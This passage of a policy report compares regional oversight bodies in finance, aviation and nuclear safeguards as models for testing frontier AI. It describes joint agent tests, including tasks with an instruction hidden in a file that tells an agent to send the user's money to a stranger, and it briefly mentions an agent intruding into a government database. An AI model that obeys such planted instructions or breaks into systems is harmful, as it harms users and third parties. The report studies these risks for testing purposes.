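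Many of ICAO's auditors are on loan from governments, like the assessors in a mutual evaluation, but they work under ICAO's direction. ICAO doesn't need a meeting of the country's neighbours to adopt their findings, so it can warn the public sooner. Papua New Guinea's mutual evaluation took 11 months to reach the meeting that adopted it. ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015, found that the authorities had been certifying airlines without proper checks, and published a "significant safety concern" that June. Thailand then had to recertify its international airlines, and ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017.

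The drawback is that one organisation has to send people everywhere. ICAO could not keep auditing every country in full on a fixed cycle, so since 2013 it has collected information from all of them continuously and chosen which to visit by risk. Between visits it depends heavily on what governments report about themselves, and some report late or carelessly, as they do when notifying ICAO of where their rules differ from its standards. Regional bodies spread the work among more people, but they have more reason than ICAO to worry that auditors will go easy on a neighbour.

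### Two inspectorates in one plant

The FATF's assessors and ICAO's auditors judge institutions, largely from documents and interviews. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can weigh and count the uranium and plutonium in a plant and compare the results with the operator's records. They also seal containers, install cameras and take samples. Two competent inspectors who check the same canister should get the same answer, so it makes sense for them to inspect together.

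In the EU, the legal basis is the Euratom Treaty and a set of three-way agreements between Euratom, its member states and the IAEA. The main agreement followed a long dispute. By the late 1960s, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg already had Euratom's inspectors in their plants and did not want a second set. The Soviet Union objected that a group of allies inspecting one another was self-inspection. Under the compromise of 1973, Euratom kept its inspectors and the IAEA gained the right to verify their findings, including by taking its own measurements. The five countries did not ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required them to accept the IAEA's safeguards, until 1975.

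Euratom and the IAEA first divided their inspection work by type of plant. The IAEA's *Safeguards in the European Union* explains that at some plants Euratom's inspectors did the checking while the IAEA's observed them, and at others they worked as a joint team. Both arrangements used two groups of people for one job. In 1992 the organisations agreed on a "New Partnership Approach", under which they share equipment and laboratory work, train inspectors together and try to send one person for each task.

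The IAEA still has to reach its own conclusion. If a Euratom inspector weighs a container of plutonium, the IAEA must be able to see the data and repeat the measurement on a sample of containers it chooses. Otherwise it would only be relaying Euratom's conclusion. This limits the savings from cooperation, since the IAEA can use fewer inspectors in Europe but cannot withdraw them all.

The IAEA needs such savings. It carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024 (IAEA, 2025), and demand is growing. European governments pay for a regional inspectorate as well as contributing to the global one, and they become dependent on the regional one. When Britain left Euratom, it had to build its own inspectorate and sign new agreements with the IAEA.

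Regional rules can also become outdated. The European Commission found in 2022 that Euratom's safeguards regulation had gradually become less effective over 17 years, mostly because of technological progress. Regional AI rules could become outdated sooner, because AI models change faster than nuclear plants.

Argentina and Brazil have a smaller arrangement. Both had secret nuclear programmes under their military governments, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. According to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024), these mutual inspections take place in addition to the IAEA's safeguards. The IAEA inspects in both countries under a four-way agreement. It coordinates its visits and shares some equipment with ABACC, but again draws its own conclusions.

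ABACC's inspectors have good reason to be thorough, because Argentina and Brazil are old rivals and each wants to know what the other is doing. Reviewers from friendly neighbouring countries may lack that incentive.

In 2004 Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant at Resende and refused to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency see them, saying that it had to protect its technology. After months of talks, they agreed that the inspectors could check the pipes and valves around the centrifuges without seeing the centrifuges themselves. AI developers are likely to raise the same objection about their models' parameters and training methods, and the answer may be similar. Testers could examine what a model does without getting a copy of it.

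### The International Network's joint tests

The AI institutes' joint tests resemble joint inspections because several institutes examine the same models. But the institutes have used these tests to develop measurement methods, not to judge any government's compliance.

Joint testing began with a pilot before the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led it, according to the Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. They tested one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on three public sets of questions, including one of school mathematics problems. The institutes did not need permission because anyone can download the model.

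In February 2025 Singapore, Japan and Britain led a second exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists the other participants as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea.

The same nine took part in the third and most ambitious exercise, on AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The Network published the first results in July 2025, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The United States had helped to lead the pilot but did not take part in either later exercise, although the third used an American institute's version of one of the tests.

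Singapore led the part of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave two models 156 tasks in English and translated the tasks into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a hidden instruction in a file telling the agent to send the user's money to a stranger. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks. The tools were simulations, so the agents could not do real damage.

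The larger model passed between 33 and 57 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language, and 46 per cent on average. The smaller one averaged 23 per cent. In the second exercise, which used ordinary conversation, the best pass rates had reached about 99 per cent. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so they can be compared only loosely, but the results suggest that a model's good behaviour in conversation does little to predict its behaviour as an agent.

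Not all the failures behind these pass rates involved harmful actions, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not work the tools. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. Seah and colleagues also warn that a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks, and that they ran each combination of model and language only once.

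Language mattered less than one might expect. The models did slightly better in English overall, but only the larger model showed this advantage. The smaller model answered about half of the Telugu tasks in the wrong language.

The grading also differed between languages, though less visibly. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people then graded the same records. One model disagreed with the human graders in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. Disagreement tended to be highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The models were usually too lenient. For example, when an agent was asked to move money out of stolen accounts, they classified the request as harmless. But in Mandarin, both were stricter than people. A region that relied on automatic grading could therefore look safer or more dangerous than another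 because of its language.

### How far the set-up moved the scores

In the other part of the third exercise, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two openly available models on hacking. They were the only members of the Network to run these tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). A regional body can therefore already do some of this work, at least if it has money and staff on the EU's scale.

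The testers used 79 tasks from a benchmark called Intercode and 40 much harder ones from Cybench. In each task, the agent has to break into a practice system or decode a file to find a hidden string of characters. Every model had ten attempts at each task. The testers then changed one setting at a time. These included temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, and the limit on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

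The table shows what happened to the two models, which Seah and colleagues call E and F.

| Change in the set-up | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench instead of Intercode | Success fell from 67.5% to 10.5% | Success fell from 56.5% to 8.2% |
| Temperature raised from 0.55 to 1.15, on Intercode | Average score fell by about 39% | No clear effect |
| Extra instructions to reason, on Intercode | 67.5% to 62.0% | 56.5% to 55.6% |
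| Step-by-step instructions with an example, on Intercode | 67.5% to 62.8% | 56.5% to 50.8% |
| One of the main tools removed | Clear drop without the command line | Small drop |
| Token limit doubled to 5 million | Almost no gain | Almost no gain on Intercode |

The choice of benchmark mattered most by far. When the testers analysed all the settings together, neither the instructions nor the loss of a tool had a statistically significant effect. This is mildly good news for regional testing, since small differences between laboratories may not matter much. But temperature had a large effect on Model E and none on Model F, so two laboratories that used different temperatures could disagree badly about Model E. They would not know beforehand whether the model they were testing was sensitive to temperature.

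Results also varied by chance. Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 57 per cent of the Intercode tasks, and Model E did so in 49 per cent. A laboratory that gave the agent one attempt could easily miss an ability that another laboratory found with ten. Results became steadier over the first five attempts and improved little after that, so five attempts is a useful minimum for testers. For a dangerous ability, though, the average may be the wrong measure, because an attacker who can try ten times needs only one success.

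Some failures were caused by faults in the tests, not by the models. In one task the instructions named a file that did not exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Keyword searches found signs of faults in the test environment in 40 per cent of Model F's failed cases and 13 per cent of Model E's. A more capable agent might have worked around these faults, but a regulator who relied on the scores could have concluded that the models were safer than they were.

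The finding about token limits is probably the most outdated. Neither model improved much with more than a million tokens. On hard tasks, Model E tended to get stuck and repeat itself until it ran out of tokens, while Model F often stopped long before reaching the limit. Agents that can work productively for hours are likely to make better use of a higher limit. A standard that fixed the limit at a million tokens based on this exercise could fail to detect the abilities of newer models.

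The Network has since begun to turn such lessons into common practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Network's members presented their first guidance for independent testers at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. Under that guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), testers should always score answers the same way but may vary the prompts, because a prompt that suits one model can hide what another can do.

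This is a good rule, and it would let a regional laboratory adapt a test without changing what counts as a pass. But the Network's common guidance deals mainly with easier tests, in which software can grade a model's answers to questions. It leaves out the tests that a frontier AI standard would need most: tests of agents, attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. It also does not cover how to interpret results. The Network's members plan to turn to agents next.

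### What a regional tester would need

A regional laboratory would first need access to the models. It can download an open one, but the most capable models usually belong to companies that do not publish the parameters. Anyone can pay to use such a model after its release, but testing it beforehand, or without some of its safeguards, requires the developer's consent or a law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House completed the framework for its voluntary tests in August, but this does not give a laboratory in Nairobi or Jakarta any right to access the models.

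The companies may be willing to go further, as several heads of AI companies have called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms. After those calls, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter on 18 September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want the evaluators to have full control over what they publish. They also say that no developer should own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find.

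A regional tester could meet these conditions, which concern companies, and still lack independence from its member governments. Those governments might be hoping for a developer's new data centre, or might be on bad terms with the developer's home country. The tester would also need protection from them, such as a fixed budget and the right to publish without their approval.

Access also has to produce evidence that others can check. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises this problem in its title. The IAEA deals with it by repeating some of the regional inspectors' measurements. An AI body could do the same by choosing a sample of a regional laboratory's tests and rerunning them on the same version of the model. The laboratory would have to keep complete records of its prompts, settings and scores.

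Secrecy makes it harder to check compliance. According to UK AISI, the Canadian institute wants testers to be as open as possible about their aims and methods but to withhold sensitive material, such as questions about biological weapons and ways to defeat a model's safeguards. This material could help an attacker. Publishing the questions could also spoil the test, because developers might train later models on them, deliberately or by accident.

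The staff of a regional laboratory would therefore need security clearances that the developer's government accepts. This may be the hardest requirement for bodies with mixed membership. The US government is unlikely to clear a laboratory that shares everything with a group of governments that includes close partners of China, and the Chinese government would have the same worry about close partners of the United States. The FATF's practice of sending drafts to its entire network could not work for these tests. The details would have to go to a small group of cleared reviewers, while other governments received the ratings and a summary.

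Lastly, the tests require computing power and people's time. The hacking tests had 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, for a maximum of almost 3 billion tokens for one model with one set of settings. The tests of fraud and leaks produced about 2,800 records from two models in nine languages, and people who knew the languages had to read them.

The second kind of work suits regional bodies well, since a laboratory in East Africa can judge an agent's Kiswahili better than one in London can, but it also takes time. According to UK AISI, the French institute advises testers with limited resources to ask which decision a test would inform, start with light tests, and go deeper only where those show something.

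### Why a review every few years is too slow

GIABA leaves at least five years between evaluations and tries not to exceed 11, while developers release new models every few months. The length of the software tasks that agents can handle doubles every seven months at even the slower of the UN panel's two rates. At that rate, it would grow about sixfold during an 18-month evaluation, and almost 400-fold in five years if the trend lasted that long. Ratings based on the models that existed at the time of one visit would be useless by the next visit.

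Institutions change more slowly than models, so reviewers could reasonably check every two or three years whether a country's institute has legal powers, competent staff and independence, and whether the government acted on the institute's last few bad results. Peer review suits these questions, and the gap between laws and results in the FATF's figures shows why reviewers should ask about results. Tests of particular models would have to happen before each major release, whatever stage the country's review had reached.

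Two features of the FATF's network would help to link these schedules. Assessors re-examine only what has changed, which could shorten a review of a country whose laws are the same as last time. Members can also ask for a new report before the next evaluation if a country's compliance gets much worse. Under an AI standard, the trigger for such a request could be a serious incident, or a test by another laboratory that found a dangerous ability the country's own institute had missed.

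## Giving technical help to countries that lack capacity

An assessor can tell a government that it has too few trained inspectors, but the government still has to find them. Regional bodies can help. Aviation provides good evidence of how well this works, because many small states share experts and ICAO's audits give each state a comparable percentage score.

### How the East African agency works

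The East African Community set up its Civil Aviation Safety and Security Oversight Agency (CASSOA) in 2007. CASSOA is one of six regional safety oversight organisations in Africa, which help their members supervise airlines, airports and pilots. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda were the first members. According to Mweni's *Overview of the East African* (2025), Burundi, Rwanda, South Sudan, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Somalia joined later.

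CASSOA's experts visit a member to look for gaps. They compare its practice with the region's model rules and check what it has done about the faults that ICAO's auditors found. They then recommend changes and follow up, as CASSOA (2023) explained to an ICAO meeting. If a member has no qualified inspector for airports, for example, the agency can arrange for another member to lend one. It also runs training courses and holds a mock audit before ICAO's real one.

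Some countries need more help than a visit can provide. South Sudan needed an aviation law, regulations, manuals and trained inspectors, so the EU and the African Civil Aviation Commission funded a project to provide them in stages. ICAO helps to match donors with countries through a partnership that includes governments, aircraft makers and the World Bank. *AFI Regional Safety Oversight Organization (RSOO) Study* (Jallow, 2021), which covers all six African organisations, reports that the partnership ranks countries by need and includes those with serious safety problems.

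CASSOA had only four technical experts to do this work in 2021. Its money comes mainly from its members' aviation authorities. Jallow puts the African organisations' 2017 budgets at between $1.25 million and $4 million.

ICAO distinguishes three levels of delegation. A regional organisation can give advice, carry out inspections to support a state's decisions, or make those decisions itself, such as whether to license a pilot. CASSOA only advises, so a Kenyan airline still gets its certificate from Kenya's authority, which can ignore that advice. In April 2025 CASSOA planned to start helping with inspections within three years, and that June a minister told the East African Legislative Assembly (2025) that the agency would first study what it lacked. In 2021 no African regional organisation could issue licences, and Jallow thought it was far too early to allow this.

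### One regulator for six states

Six small Caribbean states have delegated much more to a shared regulator, the Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority (ECCAA). Its members are Grenada, Dominica, Saint Lucia, Antigua and Barbuda, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. Under the agreement in the Parliament of Grenada's *Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority Agreement Act* (2021), the ECCAA's director general issues licences and certificates for all six.

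The member states remain responsible for safety under the Chicago Convention, and only they can change their own laws, so a shared regulator can't complete a reform that needs new laws until every state has passed them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviewed ECCAA in 2019 and made 14 recommendations. ECCAA quickly carried out 11, but the other three needed new laws in every member state. The FAA downgraded ECCAA's safety rating before the states had finished, according to the OECS's *Communiqué*, a statement by the region's heads of government.

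ICAO audited ECCAA in 2019 and sent a mission in late 2023 to check its progress. The scores come from ECCAA's *E/CAR/CATG Main Priorities and Focus Areas* (2024).

| Area | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | 59% | 73% |
| Organisation | 40% | 40% |
| Licensing of personnel | 34% | 73% |
| Flight operations | 42% | 69% |
| Airworthiness of aircraft | 77% | 92% |
| Air navigation services | 9% | 46% |

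ECCAA describes the last of these changes as a 400 per cent increase, which is correct but flattering, because more than half of the results were still unsatisfactory. The scores for airworthiness, licensing and flight operations were above the average for ICAO's North American, Central American and Caribbean region, according to St Vincent Times' *ECCAA : ICAO Validation Mission Confirms Progress in Safety Oversight*. In a 2017 presentation about ECCAA, MacPhail said its target was 90 per cent, which only airworthiness has reached.

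### Who can take the credit

ECCAA can reasonably claim some credit for these gains, because it writes the rules, issues the licences and carries out the inspections. But ICAO was also running a programme to strengthen ECCAA, and the American downgrade gave six governments a reason to act. The 2023 mission was also meant to confirm that ECCAA and its members had corrected known faults, so it was more likely to record improvements than to find new problems.

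The link is harder to establish in Africa. The average score rose from 41 per cent in 2012 to 58 per cent in 2021, when the world average was 69 per cent. Jallow warns against crediting the regional organisations with a specific share of this rise, because ICAO, donors and the states themselves were all working on the same problems. He reports that states do much better in audits when outside experts help them prepare, but this help came from ICAO's teams and a continental pool of inspectors as well as from the regional organisations.

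In 2012 only one of the eight states in the West African Economic and Monetary Union had reached 60 per cent, ICAO's target at the time. By 2021 seven had. In the neighbouring Banjul Accord Group (Cape Verde, the Gambia, Ghana, Guinea, Liberia, Nigeria and Sierra Leone), four states met the target in both years and the other three missed it both times.

Both groups had a regional safety organisation, so having one cannot explain the difference. The monetary union's regulations apply directly in its member states, and the union funds its safety body. The Banjul group's organisation, BAGASOO, depends on contributions from its members, and each state has to adopt the common rules itself. Directly binding rules and steady funding may therefore matter more than having a regional body, though two small groups are too little evidence to prove it.

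BAGASOO's director gave a more favourable account, crediting its work for a rise from 40 to 63 per cent across its seven member states since 2009, according to BusinessDay (2025). Jallow's average for the same states was 54 per cent in 2021. Both figures could be right if the states improved quickly after 2021, but the rise does not show what would have happened without BAGASOO. The seven African states that originally had no regional safety organisation averaged 58 per cent in 2021, higher than the members of three of the six organisations. That group includes Egypt and Ethiopia, which have large airlines, so the comparison is not entirely fair to the regional organisations.

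### What shortages do to the work

In 2021 BAGASOO had one full-time inspector each for airworthiness, airports and air navigation. It had none for flight operations or licensing and often borrowed inspectors in these fields from the continental pool. The southern African organisation has only one expert in most of its fields, according to *Follow-up Study for the Development and Implementation of a Strategic Plan* (Konzali, Foillard and Zizi, 2025). If that expert leaves, work in that field may stop until the organisation finds a replacement.

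Unpaid contributions are a large part of the problem. In 2021, all but one of the members of one African organisation were in arrears. Konzali and colleagues found that some organisations had never filled certain posts, and that some managers could not plan beyond the short term because they did not know whether promised money would arrive. CASSOA also struggles with late payments and high staff turnover. African Pilot (2026) adds that CASSOA's members have been slow to adopt its common technical guidance.

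The pandemic gave some idea of how a sudden shortage affects schedules. The African organisations completed 70 to 95 per cent of their planned work in 2019 but only 20 to 40 per cent in 2020, when travel restrictions coincided with late contributions. The damage to quality is harder to see. Only one of the organisations could tell Jallow how many licences and certificates its members had issued, so the others could hardly have known where inspectors were most overstretched.

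Pooling saves money only if states stop paying separately for what they have pooled. Jallow found that some national authorities were still building up full staffs of their own at the expense of the regional organisation. When a regional organisation borrows national experts to fill its own gaps, members may come to see it as another demand on the few experts they have.

To make its income steadier, BAGASOO planned to phase in a levy of $1 per passenger over five years, starting in January 2026, according to Sumaina (2025), in *Aviation*. At the full rate, 1.25 million passengers a year would cover a budget the size of the smallest African one in 2017. Passengers are a fairly safe source of money because no single passenger can influence an inspection. A similar levy on frontier AI developers would come from a handful of companies, each with a strong interest in the inspection results.

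### Help within the FATF's network

The FATF's regional bodies also coordinate help for their members and train the officials who will serve as assessors. The officials' own countries benefit too, since an official from Ghana who has assessed Sierra Leone goes home knowing what assessors look for. In June 2025 the FATF brought more than 100 representatives of donors, regional bodies, their members and training providers to Strasbourg to discuss help for countries with fewer resources. The regional bodies also reported that they were working together more and sharing experience.

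According to the FATF, evaluations and grey-listing attract money for the countries concerned. This can leave a country with mediocre ratings waiting for help while donors attend to one on the grey list. A regional body can correct for this by ranking needs itself, but only if donors accept its ranking or it has money of its own.

The regional bodies are also short of money and people. The eastern and southern African group had late fee payments on its agenda in 2024, and West Africa's GIABA relies on governments to lend it assessors. A body that cannot fill a team of five or six has to postpone the visit or accept less experienced people. All nine regional bodies are due to adopt their first report in the new round of evaluations by early 2027, so they will be competing for some of the same experts.

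### When the adviser is also the judge

At the Strasbourg meeting, the regional bodies also described how they were preparing their members for the new round of evaluations, which the bodies themselves will carry out. For instance, if the Asia/Pacific Group's secretariat advised Fiji on a company ownership law, a bad rating for that law would also reflect badly on the secretariat.

The FATF network's rules on conflicts of interest and outside review should stop someone who helped to write Fiji's law from rating it. They do less to prevent conflicts of interest in the secretariat, which supports the assessors and may also have organised the country's training. Nobody appears to have compared the ratings of countries that a secretariat advised with those of countries it did not, so it is unclear how well the safeguards work.

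East African aviation separates assistance from assessment more clearly, because CASSOA holds the mock audit and ICAO gives the official score. If CASSOA judged a member too generously, ICAO's auditors would probably discover it. But ICAO has a milder version of the same conflict, because it both assisted ECCAA and checked its progress. The American review was valuable partly because it came from a regulator with no stake in ICAO's programme.

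CASSOA's governance could also become a problem. The heads of its members' aviation authorities sit on its board, which is reasonable for an agency that only gives advice. Once its staff inspect airlines on behalf of those authorities, they may find it awkward to report failings to the board. In October 2024 ICAO assessed CASSOA under the scheme described in ICAO's *RRAP*. The assessors praised its rules and organisation but wanted better training, monitoring and quality control. Outside assessment is a good safeguard, although this one was limited to the agency's general organisation and its work on airworthiness.

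Completely separating accident investigation from regulation is expensive for small organisations. Investigators need to be independent of the regulator because its mistakes may have contributed to a crash. The Banjul states therefore created a separate agency for investigations, while the southern African organisation combines both jobs. But the Banjul agency had only one full-time investigator in 2021 and had to rely on member states to provide more.

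Donors can also influence what regional bodies do. Konzali and colleagues found that donors mostly pay for particular events, courses and tools, not for running costs. According to Jallow, the African organisations' practical help to states was mostly limited to certifying airports, through a project under ICAO's Africa plan. This may have been the right choice, because airports were one of the continent's weakest areas, but organisations with little money of their own could not easily have chosen differently.

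Donors understandably avoid funding running costs, since they want to see results. In a separate aviation programme, the EU complained that about 40 per cent of spending had gone to staff and project management, according to The Standard's *COMESA, Kenya and EU push for aviation safety*. Yet the regional organisations lack qualified staff. Contributions without conditions would let them set their own priorities, but little such money is available. On 30 November 2025, ICAO's safety plan for Africa held about $125,000 of it, against a budget of $552,000.

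### What governments want for AI

Governments put capacity-building first in the UN's consultations, while most other groups put safety first. These priorities partly overlap, because a ministry with no one who can test AI systems can make little use of a safety standard. But capacity-building can also mean data centres, start-ups and courses for office workers, which do little for safety. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel says countries differ not just in their access to AI but also in their ability to influence its development, including through public institutions.

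At the Bridgetown summit in November 2026, participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) gives no size, price or funder for these pools.

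GPUs would let a regional laboratory run open models itself and keep its test questions private. They would help much less with closed models, which run on machines the developer owns or has chosen. A region that received only GPUs would still be unable to test many of the most capable models before their release.

ASEAN's *Responsible AI Roadmap* for 2025 to 2030 follows a cycle similar to the one in aviation, moving from an analysis of gaps to recommendations, then to action, and back to the analysis. It sorts countries by readiness into "emerging", "promising" and "advanced". It advises emerging countries to write a national strategy and name an agency to lead it, and advanced countries to update their governance rules and strengthen their cybersecurity policies. Its eight regional priorities include training public officials, improving digital infrastructure and supporting start-ups,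 but not testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

The ASEAN AI Safety Network could fill that gap, since its tasks include sharing knowledge and coordinating research. Its founding declaration left ministers to work out a lasting source of funding, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. Lasting funding matters because donors can disappear. The US Agency for International Development paid for the roadmap, and the American government closed that agency in 2025.

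### Ten teams or one: an illustration

Suppose ten states without frontier developers want to test AI models before their hospitals and power companies use them. Each could hire five testers, or they could share a regional team of 20 and each keep one official at home to turn the results into national decisions.

All the prices and staff numbers here are assumptions, meant to show how the costs vary. Each post costs $120,000 a year. The International Network's hacking tests needed at most about 3 billion tokens for one model in one configuration, which would cost about $30,000 at $10 per million tokens. Each national team can afford ten such runs a year, and the regional team about 33. Access costs cover lawyers, negotiations with developers, secure rooms and security clearances.

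| Yearly cost | Ten national teams | One regional team |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | $6.0m (50 people) | $2.4m (20 people) |
| Officials at home | Included above | $1.2m (10 people) |
| Computing | $3.0m | $1.0m |
| Access | $2.0m | $0.4m |
| **Total** | **$11.0m** | **$5.0m** |
| **Per state** | **$1.1m** | **$0.5m** |

The regional team costs less than half as much, and would still cost only about half if salaries were twice as high. It could also do better work, because a team of 20 could include specialists in hacking, biology, AI agents and several local languages, which five people can hardly cover. A developer would negotiate one agreement instead of ten, and would probably take a request on behalf of ten markets more seriously than one from a single small state.

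Africa's experience suggests that states could lose these savings in two ways. The regional team's budget, excluding the officials who stay in each state, is $3.8 million, or $380,000 from each of the ten states. If three states did not pay, the team would lose $1.14 million, more than the cost of nine of its 20 testers. If all ten states paid for the regional team but also kept their national teams, the total cost would rise to almost $15 million, well above the cost of not pooling.

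The ten states would also depend on a single laboratory, so one mistake could mislead all of them. They could reduce this risk by paying an institute outside the region to repeat a sample of the tests. If a region already has a strong institute, as ASEAN does in Singapore, paying it to expand may cost less than starting a new one, but the other members would then depend even more on one country.

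### Safer models or safer use

The first argument against counting such training as protection from frontier risk is that most developers are in the United States and China. Another 20 testers in East Africa would not change how a company in California trains its next model, and they might not get access to it in time to influence its release. Experienced evaluators are also scarce, and teaching abroad takes time they could spend testing new models. Some of the people they train will probably leave for better-paid jobs with developers, much as aviation inspectors leave CASSOA.

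Supporters of training can answer that dangerous models can cause harm outside the countries where companies build them. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database, and the next target might be a country where nobody would recognise such an intrusion or know whom to tell. Trained staff can spot incidents early, protect hospitals and power grids, and find failures in languages that developers rarely check. They can also stop a company from avoiding safeguards by moving its service to a country with no competent regulator. There is also a political argument, because governments that rank capacity-building first may refuse to join a safety arrangement that offers none.

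Both arguments are partly right, because they concern different kinds of training. Teaching officials to buy and use AI well mainly makes adoption safer, which is worthwhile but does little about a model that evades its developer's control. Training in incident response, cyber defence and the testing of agents is more likely to reduce frontier risk, even in countries with no developers. Donors and regional bodies should therefore budget for the two separately. Otherwise adoption programmes, which are larger and more popular, could take most of the money while governments report all of it as safety spending.

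## Making countries and companies comply

Training and equipment make little difference when a government or company could comply but would rather not. Regional bodies have few ways to change its mind. Those in the FATF's network can write to the responsible minister, send a delegation and eventually suspend a member, but they control no banks, ports or markets.

Moneyval, the European body, took a stronger step in June 2014, when it asked its members to have their banks take extra care with business from Bosnia and Herzegovina, which had not passed the laws it had promised. A year later the FATF put Bosnia on its grey list, where it stayed until February 2018. Moneyval could address only its own members, whereas banks all over the world follow the FATF's list.

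Pressure to comply usually comes from whoever controls something the government or company needs. A country with weak money-laundering rules needs foreign banks, shipowners need ports, and AI developers want to sell to the EU's 450 million people.

### How a country reaches the grey list

The FATF reviews countries that get enough bad ratings in their mutual evaluations. In the last round, it could review a country rated non-compliant or partially compliant on at least 20 of the 40 recommendations, and Papua New Guinea had 23 such ratings. It could also review a country for very low effectiveness ratings or for refusing to take part in a regional body.

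The FATF then normally gives the country a year to fix its worst problems, which explains most of Papua New Guinea's 17-month wait. A joint group with chairs from the FATF and the regional bodies reviews the country's progress. If the group finds too little, the FATF and the government agree on an action plan with deadlines, and the FATF's members decide by consensus to list the country. Kuwait, Iraq and Bosnia, the other three countries listed in 2026, waited 18 to 20 months after their evaluations.

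The regional body takes part in the review and then helps the country carry out its plan. The FATF's *grey list* of 19 June 2026 covered 22 countries and territories, none of which had its own seat at the FATF.

To leave the list, a country has to convince the FATF that its reforms are working. The FATF listed Bulgaria in October 2023 and decided in June 2026 that the country had substantially completed its plan. A team then had to visit to check that the reforms had begun and that the government still supported them. Bulgaria left the list on 30 October.

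Missing an FATF deadline has no automatic consequence. Haiti has been on the grey list since June 2021 and Cameroon since June 2023, and both have missed all their deadlines. The FATF acknowledges Haiti's security crisis and only urges it to continue. It was less patient with Vietnam, which it warned in October about slow reform, according to Ghosh and Strohecker (2026), in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*.

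The black list is for countries that do not cooperate or that leave serious problems unsolved. It contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, such as limiting financial dealings with them. For Myanmar, which was still on the grey list in early 2021, it asks only for stricter checks, as Newsroom America reports.

One regional organisation, the EU, turns these warnings into law. The European Commission's *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level* explains that the Commission has to identify high-risk countries itself. EU banks must then apply extra checks to business with those countries, including grey-listed ones, which is more than the FATF asks. The Commission's list mostly follows the FATF's, but in December 2025 the Commission decided to add Russia. The EU could do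 this because, unlike the Asia/Pacific Group, it has its own law and banks that must obey it.

### What listing costs a country

The best-known estimate comes from Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund. A simple comparison of listed and unlisted countries would mislead, because a country with weak laws might lose investment anyway. The two economists therefore used a model of this form:

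*y* = α*d* + β*x* + μ + ε

For each country and quarter, *y* is capital inflows as a share of GDP. The variable *d* equals 1 around the time of a listing and 0 otherwise, *x* stands for other influences, μ for the country's usual level of inflows, and ε for whatever remains unexplained. The effect of listing is α.

Choosing what to put in *x* is the hard part. Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 candidates, including interest rates, credit ratings and many combinations of them. They used lasso, a method that drops variables that add little to a prediction. They ran it once to find what predicts inflows and again to find what predicts listing, then put both sets of variables into an ordinary regression. Without the second run, lasso might have dropped a variable that strongly affects a country's chance of being listed but only slightly affects inflows. The estimated effect of listing would then have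 included that variable's effect.

The data covered 81 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017, and the FATF had listed 28 of them. Inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP around a listing, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4.6 to 10.5. Direct investment, portfolio investment (mainly shares and bonds) and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3 to 3.6 per cent. During the global financial crisis, only a quarter of emerging economies had a quarterly fall larger than 7.6 per cent.

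That figure is a share of quarterly GDP, so a country that produces $40 billion a year would receive about $760 million less in a quarter. The estimate also depends on the period measured. It was 4.8 per cent with one quarter on each side of a listing and 8.2 per cent with four. Listings made up only 0.7 per cent of the observations, and inflows tended to recover quickly after the initial fall.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, found a much smaller effect. Bank and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or $130 million to $260 million for the same country. To separate the effect of the listing itself from what banks had already done during the evaluation, Lagarda and Verastegui compared flows just before and just after the FATF published its decision, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage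 points. The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. Inflows recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after a country left the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

Other evidence is mixed. Kida and Paetzold cite data from SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for payments, in which listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad but sent about as many as before. They also cite several studies that found little or no effect on bank flows.

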